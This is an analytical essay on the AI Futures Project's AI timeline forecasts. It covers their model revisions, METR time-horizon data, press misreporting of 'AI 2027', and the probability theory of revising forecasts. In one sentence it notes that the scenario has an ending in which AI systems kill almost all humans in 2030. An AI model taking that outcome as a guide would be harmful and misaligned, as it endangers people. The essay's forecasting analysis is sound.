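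Lifland and Kokotajlo kept the superexponential curve that titotal had criticized in the April model. Kokotajlo reported that switching to a steady doubling rate, with his other settings unchanged, moved his AC forecast from 2029 to 2034. Steady doubling at the faster pace seen since 2024, about once every four months, gave 2030. He wasn't sure the other settings should stay unchanged, because he thought a steady curve would also change what a given horizon meant.

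A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that no AI could have an infinite horizon, just as chess programs far better than grandmasters can't solve infinitely long puzzles. The physicist argued that an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, since someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, and that the AI's horizon could keep doubling steadily from there.

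One of the authors replied by explaining how a horizon could become infinite. An AI starts a task ahead of a person because it knows more, but the person improves faster with time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI starts 10 points ahead, the person gains 5 points an hour and the AI gains 3. The person catches up after 10 ÷ (5 − 3) = 5 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI gains 4 points an hour, the horizon is 10 hours; at 4.5 it is 20, and at 4.75 it is 40. Each doubling of the horizon takes half as large an increase in the AI's rate as the last, and at 5 points an hour the person never catches up. The physicist doubted that these rates would stay constant, and expected both people and machines to gain less and less from extra time and eventually reach a ceiling.

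Lifland had also raised the required horizon from ten years in the April model to 125 years on METR's scale, even though the AC is the weaker milestone. The increase adds about 3.6 doublings, which would take 16 months at the April model's steady pace of 4.5 months each, but less than three months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Another reader thought 125 years was too high, because METR tests AI systems with basic tools and better tools might let a system divide a long project into short pieces. An author agreed that lowering the requirement a bit would be reasonable, but said the effect hadn't seemed large enough to include.

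### From coding to AGI

An AC writes programs but may choose its experiments badly. For later milestones, the model tracks research taste, the authors' term for skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Their working definition of AGI is TED-AI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The next milestone is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at those tasks.

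The April forecast's supplement on what happens after an SC assumed that each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. The December model estimates this rate from how quickly AI systems have passed through the human range of ability on various measures. In its median case, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months under the April assumption and about 45 months under the December estimate.

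The authors are very uncertain whether the doublings will get faster. They do in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as the April forecast. The new model also lets the company's stock of chips grow between full coding automation and superintelligence, which shortens that period. Its median length still increased, so dates for AGI and superintelligence moved later for a reason separate from the delay to coding automation.

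### Where the five years came from

The authors compared the two models using Lifland's inputs for both and the old milestone, the SC, so that the change of definition would not affect the result. With every input at its median, the April time-horizon model gave January 2027 if doublings got easier and September 2028 if they didn't. The new model gives December 2031, about three to five years later. The announcement had first put the delay at about three years, and on 8 January the authors fixed a problem in the comparison that moved the new dates slightly later.

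They explained the five-year version, because both models then assume that doublings get easier:

| Cause | Approximate delay | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about how the time horizon grows | 1 year | New evidence (0.6 years), otherwise change of judgement |
| AI speeds up research less before the SC arrives | 2 years | Correction and remodelling |
| The leading company's chips and staff grow more slowly | 1 year | Change of judgement |
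| Experiments need computation as well as labour | 1 year | Remodelling |

Only 0.6 of the five years clearly came from new measurements, which showed that 80% time horizons had lengthened more slowly than Lifland's April inputs had implied. Even that may overstate the evidence for delay because, as the authors noted, they had not counted the strong 50% horizon result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table is consistent with their statement that better modelling had changed their views more than new data had.

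The two-year item has two causes. The April model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, which overestimates progress. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the previous one, and a company's research effort doubles every year. Software efficiency then doubles once a year. If AI permanently doubles what each researcher gets done, the April assumption gives 20 doublings in ten years. The company would actually get 11, because doubling its research effort adds only one doubling in total.

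The other cause is that the April model gave AI systems of intermediate ability too much influence on research. About half of this came from the interpolation bug that titotal's test had exposed. The rest came from the authors' choice of a method that was more optimistic about early AI systems than the new model is.

The one-year item for experiments addresses an omission in the April model, which treated labour as the only input to software progress. If AI lets researchers write experiments ten times faster but the company's chips are already in full use, they can choose better experiments but can't run many more. A reader had made the same objection to Cotra's 2022 revision.

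The authors opened the announcement by calling the new model a significant upgrade and attributed the delay to improved modelling. They admitted the bug and the hidden assumption only further down, and that admission describes the two-year item more accurately than "improved modelling" does. The change for experiments corrected an omission, although any model leaves things out and the April authors had never claimed theirs was complete.

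Part of the five-year delay was already known before the December model. The delay is counted from the model as published in April, but Lifland's May version had already added 13 months for research getting harder, and fixing the bug had added nine more. Those 22 months are close to the two years in the table. Anyone who had followed the corrections since the summer would have seen the old model's median reach November 2029, and the December model was roughly two and a half years later than that.

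In December Lifland wrote that he was glad his April median for the SC, 2030, had been later than the model's, and that it now looked "more right". He again set his forecast later than the model's, but by less than he otherwise would have, because the group had tested the new model much better.

### The authors' own medians

The model's dates were only part of what the authors believed. The AI Futures Project later collected their overall medians for AGI:

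| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The authors treat a year given without a month as the middle of that year. By that convention, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years between April and January, and Lifland's moved three and a half. Lifland's apparent move from 2035 to January 2035 is a change of half a year at most, and may only reflect a more precise figure.

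Kokotajlo gave his August figure after talking with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reasoning he broadly endorsed. In November he wrote that events were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" and that his forecast was now around 2030. Lifland based his November figure on early results from the new model, which the group had not yet published.

By December, the model's forecast differed from Kokotajlo's intuition. He still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, taking a year or two longer, and found it hard to believe that an AC was more than five years away. But he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. The faster growth in horizons since 2024 did not change his mind, because he thought it most likely came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. He expected growth to slow within a year or two, since companies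 could not keep up that expansion once reinforcement learning took up most of their training computation.

He checked the result against a much cruder extrapolation of AI revenue. Leading AI companies together earned about $20 billion a year, and this was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, in about six years, at the end of 2031. He gave this estimate some weight, but less than he gave the model.

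Kokotajlo also mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates, and said he expected to move his forecast somewhat earlier when he reviewed it in one to three months. He still left his median unchanged, which is odd because a forecaster who already expects to move earlier has a reason to make some of that change now. He said he would count it as evidence for earlier dates if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and for later dates if it only doubled.

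Both authors thought a very early date was possible. Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance that things would go "crazy" by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by mid-2027, and his median was mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085.

### The headlines

The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) appeared on 6 January, and the Irish Examiner also ran it as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It reported that he and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and set 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. It also said that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines,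 but it didn't give their dates.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also called 2027 the most likely year. It reported a delay of about three years, a date of 2034 for superintelligence and Kokotajlo's own "around 2030". The Washington Post's headline was "The world has a few more years".

Inc went further in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026). A blog's repost of the article begins by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. He had not predicted this. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI systems kill almost all humans in 2030, and in the other they don't.

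The Guardian's article linked the delay to a wider change of mood. An AI risk expert told the paper that other forecasters had moved their dates later as they realised how uneven AI performance is, and that the world's inertia would slow everything down. The authors had attributed most of the delay in their model to how it treated research, and less than a year of it to AI's measured progress. Readers of the article could easily conclude instead that the authors had moved their dates because AI had disappointed them, and Kokotajlo's November remark about slower events partly supports that reading.

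### The authors' reply

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead replied on 27 January. The AI Futures Project wrote that it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, and that the authors still believed it might come soon. They sorted the errors they saw by outlet:

| Complaint | Guardian | Independent | Washington Post | Inc | Daily Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
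| Implied that the authors had been confident of 2027 | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Compared the old modal year with the new model's median-parameter date | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |

They added that the Washington Post had also compared the old modal year with the new medians in one of Kokotajlo's posts. Their list understated the error in Inc, which wrote that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence for 2034, a date that evidently came from Lifland's settings. The complaint about confidence seems too harsh for the Guardian article, which did say "most likely", although its opening left a stronger impression than that qualification.

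The comparison of dates was the more serious mistake. Only part of the seven-year gap between 2027 and 2034 was a change of mind. About one year of it is the difference between the scenario's date and Kokotajlo's median of 2028 when he published it. His median then moved by about two and a half years, to December 2030. The remaining three and a half years come from replacing his median for AGI with a date for superintelligence, a later milestone, calculated from Lifland's inputs.

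A fair comparison keeps the person, the milestone and the statistic the same. The medians for coding in the table are the authors' overall forecasts, with the January dates from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
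| Kokotajlo's median for coding | 2028 (SC) | late 2029 (AC) | about 1.5 years |
| Lifland's median for coding | 2030 (SC) | early 2032 (AC) | about 1.5 years |
| Time-horizon model, Lifland's median inputs | January 2027 (SC) | December 2031 (SC) | about 5 years |

The coding medians understate the delay, because an AC is easier to build than an SC. With Lifland's inputs, the new model reaches an AC in late 2030 and an SC about a year later. Adding that year brings each author's coding delay to about two and a half years. The Independent's figure of three years was therefore a reasonable summary of how far the authors had moved, although it appeared beside two dates seven years apart.

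The last row shows that the newspapers were partly right. When the Guardian reported that autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, its dates matched a comparison the authors had published. The mistake was to present the output of a model with Lifland's inputs as a change in Kokotajlo's beliefs.

Median-parameter dates could also make the authors seem to expect AI milestones sooner than they did. Lifland said his median for AGI, January 2035, was a year and a half earlier than his model's, which puts the model's median around the middle of 2036. Yet the press gave a date of 2034 for superintelligence, calculated from his inputs, so the harder milestone seemed to come before the easier one. The fix of 8 January, which moved the model's dates slightly later, may explain some of this. The rest is the gap between a median-parameter date and a median, which widens when some runs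 take decades.

### The title and the website

The authors had made some of these mistakes easy to make. They acknowledged that comparing their dates was "tricky", since the new modal year was no more prominent than the old medians had been. They had also named the scenario after 2027, although Kokotajlo and Lifland both put the chance of AGI by the end of that year below 50%. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, a title based on the most likely year will usually look too early, even if the forecast is good.

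In *50* (2026), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, Lifland said the group had tried to write what it thought most likely on the important points, but that "we could debate" whether this meant the median or the mode for dates. The group kept the story's date because moving the whole story back would have taken a lot of work, but changing the title or printing their medians beside it would have taken much less work.

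The disclosure was public, but readers who knew only the title would not have seen it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post by one of the scenario's authors, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Kokotajlo told an interviewer that his guess was by then closer to 2028.

Before the January clarification, a forum commenter had warned the group that people would take a revised date as proof that the authors had backed out of their prediction and that AI didn't work. The commenter thought a short, plain message such as "nearly unchanged: 2028 not 2027" would earn more trust in the long run. Kokotajlo replied that the group was worried too. He disliked the idea of renaming the scenario, which seemed a drastic way to repeat something the authors had said from the beginning, but he said they might have to "suck it up and do it". He preferred to publish more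 scenarios with other dates, starting with one set around 2032 to represent Lifland's median.

Visitors to the new model's web page first saw dates calculated from Lifland's inputs, although Kokotajlo led the project and was the person journalists wrote about. A note at the top left said whose inputs they were, but visitors could copy a date without reading it. The announcement's comparison with the April model also used only Lifland's inputs. When a commenter there described the change as a move from 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo explained that his own was "more like from 2027 to 2029". His median at publication had been 2028, not 2027, though he may have meant the old model's output.

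Another commenter said the authors had lost some trust because of the apparent move to 2031. Counting from the start of 2023, when the commenter thought the current era of AI had begun, the wait had doubled from four years to eight. By Kokotajlo's medians for coding, the wait grew from about five and a half years to almost seven, and the second figure is for the easier milestone. The commenter also asked for smaller predictions with names attached, so that readers could check the forecasters before 2031.

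After the articles appeared, the authors kept the scenario's title but changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. The clarification named the author of each forecast and listed modal years, medians and median-parameter dates separately.

The authors wrote to the general contact address of each publication. One replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong.

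## February to December 2026: the dates move earlier again

Sixteen days after the AI Futures Project responded to the newspapers, its members Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. This was consistent with the delay the press had just reported. But the group then updated its forecasts in April, August and November, moving the dates earlier each time.

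### Grading the scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means that the quantity grew as fast as in *AI 2027*, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the group published the scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, while OpenAI's was at that level in October. That growth took about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly one third.

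They graded 15 predictions, with a plain mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the authors were mostly uncertain about how capable a given amount of computation would make an AI. They therefore combined the results by category, which gave 58% to 66%.

The clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5% by then and 81% by the end of the year. AI also sped up research on AI software much less than predicted, and one critic noted that, by the authors' own estimate, the uplift was only 17% of the forecast. The shortfall came mainly from Lifland and Kokotajlo lowering their estimate of what the uplift had been in early 2025, so their new figure for the end of the year was close to their old one for the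 beginning.

Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace, although the authors guessed that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

Time horizons got two grades. METR's 80% horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, and at 0.66 times the pace of the scenario website's mistaken curve, which titotal had criticised. The first grade is the fairer test of the model, while the second is fairer for judging the forecast that the website's visitors had seen.

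Lifland and Kokotajlo then used this pace to estimate new dates. In the scenario, the rapid phase from full coding automation to superintelligence fills 2027. It begins in January, 21 months after publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, so at 65% of the scenario's pace the phase would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with much confidence whether the rapid phase would begin in 2027.

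In July they added a note that newer data put the pace nearer 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They had dropped older predictions from the second grading, in particular the benchmark scores for mid-2025 and the computing figures for late 2025. Dropping the SWE-bench miss would have raised the average, though removing the computing figures, which were mostly on pace, would probably have lowered it. Part of the apparent speedup may therefore come from the change in what they counted. They also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they lacked data.

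The biggest error in the second grading was the forecast of how much the public would care about AI. The survey the authors used to measure this showed no progress, but they thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. The scenario's chapter on mid-2026 was also wrong. It describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and concentrating on getting chips, and the leading American company being secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The authors thought neither had happened, but that the scenario was about right to put Chinese models six months behind.

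Kokotajlo used the pace as a separate forecasting method. He calculated that an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after publication, a few months before its superhuman coder. The method assumes that the rest of the scenario has the right shape. If AI begins to speed up its own development earlier or later than in the scenario, the past pace of revenue and benchmarks will be a poor guide to later progress.

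### The April update

The first revision of the year's forecasts came about three months after the December model. Kokotajlo's median for an AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project listed these main causes:

| Change | Whose forecast | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
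| METR's new task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 | both | New evidence |
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | both | New evidence |
| Current doubling time of the horizon cut from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | both | New evidence and change of judgement |
| Required 80% horizon cut from 3 years to 1 | Kokotajlo | Change of judgement |

The authors gave three reasons for the doubling time, which fall into two kinds. The new suite showed a faster trend than the old one, and the new models continued the fast trend of 2024 onward. The authors had also reanalysed data they already had. In December, Kokotajlo had expected the fast trend to fade within a year or two.

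If an AC is ten doublings away and the doubling time is constant, it takes 55 months to reach at 5.5 months per doubling and 40 months at 4. Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings and saves about another six months. Lifland's revision is consistent with the doubling time having the larger effect, because his median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's even though he did not cut his requirement.

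Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The same model led Cotra to call her software forecasts much too conservative. A new model's performance is only indirect evidence about the horizon an AC needs. But if a model with a horizon of about 12 hours was already more useful in real work than he had expected, a given horizon on METR's scale may indicate more practical usefulness than he had thought. He offered no calculation for the new figure.

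The authors also cited revenue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year. Kokotajlo had said in December that fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 would count as evidence for earlier dates. Some researchers at AI companies had repeated their predictions that AI would soon automate AI research. The authors gave this a little weight, because if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

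### METR's changes to its measurements

METR changed its measurements twice in early 2026. In January, it moved to the new task suite and estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* that 50% horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months and Lifland's of four and a half were therefore more cautious than METR's figure for that period. In March, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*).

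The AI Futures Project didn't mention the March correction among its reasons for the April update, so it is unclear whether the forecasts included it. The effect would have been small. A 20% cut removes log₂(1.25), or 0.32, doublings. If horizons had seemed to double seven times in 28 months, the corrected count would be 6.7, and the doubling time would rise from 4 months to about 4.2. With ten doublings still to go, the forecast would move about three months later, while the project had just moved it a year and a half earlier.

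### Uplift and revenue

In August, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates less but changed their method more. They wrote that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting an AC, because the required horizon was unclear and people still disagreed about the superexponential curve that titotal had criticized. They kept time horizons but added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

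Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolated uplift minus 1, the part that AI contributes. If this doubles at a constant rate, the wait for an AC is:

Months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the AC. The contribution must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, and so gives May 2028. Other inputs that the authors discussed would change the answer considerably:

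| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The 1.2 is the top of the range from METR's second developer trial, which METR itself thought too low. The 4 is the average that Anthropic's employees reported in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo also used a private estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, who thought AI made AI researchers about 1.7 times as productive in all their work, not just coding. The choice of estimate for today's uplift alone shifts the arrival date by up to 20 months.

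The doubling time estimate relies heavily on reports from the same employees. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so AI's contribution grew 12-fold (from 0.25 to 3), doubling about every two months. Part of this growth came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo argued that employees probably exaggerate, but that a constant exaggeration would not hide a fast trend. He settled on five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

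The full model uses today's uplift and its growth rate to calculate the effective compute at which AI could do every coding task. Each doubling takes less time as the AC approaches, partly because AI speeds up research.

For revenue, the authors used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The authors extended this relationship to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC. They expected growth to slow from tenfold a year and used a median of five- to sevenfold. Revenue is easy to observe, but the method leaves out profit margins and how much computation a company reserves for customers, both of which affect revenue.

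All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason to be more confident. This agreement is weak support because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledged in a footnote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift figures.

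### Repairs to the model

The August version also replaced an approximation in the code, which had assumed that progress today was as fast as it would be if only humans did the research. The assumption was convenient when AI contributed little, but the authors thought it was becoming false. In an invented example, effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year with AI's help and would grow by 1.0 without it, and the time horizon doubled three times last year. Under the old method, each order of magnitude counts as three doublings, so nine more doublings need three orders of magnitude, or 2.7 years at the actual pace. But each order of magnitude produced only 2.7 doublings, so nine more need 3.3 orders of magnitude, or three years. The approximation makes the date in this example about three months too early, and the error would have grown as AI contributed more. The change is a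 correction, although the assumption was less wrong when the authors adopted it.

The authors also added the time a company needs to train new models with improved algorithms. Without this delay, the model had overestimated the chance of very fast progress after the AC. Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time, thought the model might omit similar delays that nobody had noticed, so he lowered his model result, a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030, to 60%.

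Halstead's median and the revisions by the other two authors are as follows:

| Median date of an AC | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% interval in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

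### What the dates now assume

In August the authors also clarified what they were forecasting. Their supplementary material had implied that the dates allowed for obstacles such as government intervention, but they had not thought much about such obstacles, and some of them had explicitly assumed there would be none. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible.

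This redefinition can move a median a long way. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one-in-four chance that governments or companies will halt progress for decades. The probability of an AC by any near date is then three quarters of what it would be without a halt, so it reaches 50% only when the probability without a halt reaches 67%. Kokotajlo's August forecast reaches 67% some time between November 2027 and April 2030, but Lifland's might not reach it until as late as 2070.

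The dates before August are therefore hard to compare with later ones, because it is unclear how much each author had allowed for obstacles. The move from April to August was only about five to seven months, and the new assumption could account for part of it. The timelines model of April 2025 is easier to compare, since Lifland and Jurkovic explicitly assumed no war, pandemic or government slowdown. If a deliberate slowdown happens, nobody will be able to score the new forecasts directly.

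### METR's report on Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI, used mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

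Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the group's largest revision of the year in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the normal pace of 1 means AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings. The group calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas AI's contribution to research had been among the measures furthest behind in the earlier gradings.

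The authors now focused on a new milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with an SAR would rather keep its AI and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. All the authors now expected one in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development a lot. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

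An SAR must choose good experiments as well as write code, so it is harder to build than an AC. Yet Lifland's new date for an SAR was more than two years earlier than the date he gave in August for an AC.

The group used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that employees report | mid-2028 |
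| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method discards every simulation that does not match METR's estimate. This is a standard way to update on evidence, but it assumes the model's structure is sound. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of a model that gave the observation a 4% chance, and put the other 10% on an alternative that gave it a 50% chance. After the observation, the alternative would have a probability of 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.036), or 58%. A surprise of this size is a reason to question the model as well as to select its fastest runs. The authors looked for what had gone wrong, but called the analysis highly preliminary and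 reached no strong conclusions. When the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast was later than February's.

The revision came mostly from new evidence, and the forecasters named METR's report as the biggest single source. Outsiders can check little of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of what METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

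### Arguments over the November update

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought it was overdue. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he asked why forecasters had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people now expected superintelligence that year when it was only a possibility.

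Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely endorsed its findings, but later argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that people were updating too quickly. His first objection concerns the step from an SAR to TED-AI. Many people who expect advanced AI late think the difficulty comes after AI research has sped up, for example in collecting data from other fields. METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research, so its findings should not change their minds about that. This objection does not affect the forecast for the SAR, but it weakens the 35% to 65% for TED-AI.

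His second objection does affect the SAR. METR had ruled out training computation as the cause, but not computation for experiments. Tadepalli thought Anthropic had almost certainly increased experimental computation faster than usual, because more productive researchers can use more experiments. If it had grown at twice its normal rate, a model by Greenblatt would predict a 1.24-fold speed-up without any greater contribution from AI. Tadepalli expected experimental computation to explain roughly as much as AI labour. If each explained half of the 1.9-fold pace, AI's share would be 1.45-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

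Tadepalli also distrusted the productivity uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. He calculated that even a sevenfold uplift would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converted this to an uplift of about 1.3 times, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

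METR itself had treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence, so this objection counts more against the extrapolation of reported uplift, which gave mid-2028, than against METR's measured pace. If Tadepalli's alternative figures of 1.24 from experiments and 1.12 from AI labour simply multiply, they give 1.39, which is below METR's interval for Anthropic's speed-up and so leaves part of it unexplained. Tadepalli accepted that the true uplift was probably higher than OpenAI's survey implied.

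## How to weigh a revised forecast

Between April 2025 and November 2026, Lifland moved his forecasts later twice and earlier three times. These revisions could show that he learns from evidence, or that his numbers mean little. Probability theory helps distinguish these explanations, but it works much better for forecasts stated as probabilities than for those stated as dates.

### Which revisions a forecaster can foresee

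A forecaster who expects new evidence to raise a probability on average should raise it now. Today's probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, each weighted by how likely it is. Writers on rationality call this rule conservation of expected evidence, and economists call it the martingale property. It follows from the arithmetic of conditional probability. If *A* is the arrival of some AI system by a fixed date and *E* is a possible observation, then:

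P(*A*) = P(*E*) × P(*A* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*A* given not *E*)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of an Automated Coder (AC) by the end of 2030, and a new benchmark result is due next month. She sees a 30% chance of a strong result, which would raise her forecast to 61%, and a 70% chance of a weak one, which would lower it to 31%. Her forecast is consistent even though she will probably lower it, because the weighted average of the two revised forecasts is 0.3 × 61% + 0.7 × 31% = 40%. If she instead thought that a weak result would leave her forecast at 40%, she would be inconsistent, because the average would be 46.3% and that should already be her forecast.

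The rule covers the probability of arrival by a fixed date. A median is a date, and a consistent forecaster can expect it to move in a known direction. Take someone who believes, every year, that there is a 5% chance of the milestone arriving in the next 12 months. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is 0.95^*n*, which falls to one half when *n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.95, or about 13.5. The median is always 13.5 years away, so it slips by a year every year:

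| Start of year, with no arrival yet | Median | Chance of arrival before 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | mid-2033 | 51% |
| 2021 | mid-2034 | 49% |
| 2025 | mid-2038 | 37% |
| 2030 | mid-2043 | 19% |

By 2030 this forecaster has pushed the median back by ten years without making a mistake or changing any belief about how hard the problem is. The probability in the last column also falls every year, but it obeys the rule. At the start of 2020 there was a 5% chance that the milestone would arrive within the year, raising the probability to 100%, and a 95% chance that it would not, lowering the probability to 48.7%. The weighted average, 0.95 × 48.7 + 0.05 × 100, is about 51.2%, which was the probability at the start of 2020.

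A forecaster can be right to revise in the same direction several times in a row. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin give an example in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), in which a politician wins an election only by getting through every remaining week without a gaffe. If there are three weeks left and each has an even chance of a gaffe, an observer's belief in victory should rise from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2 to 1 as long as nothing happens, and drop to zero at the first gaffe.

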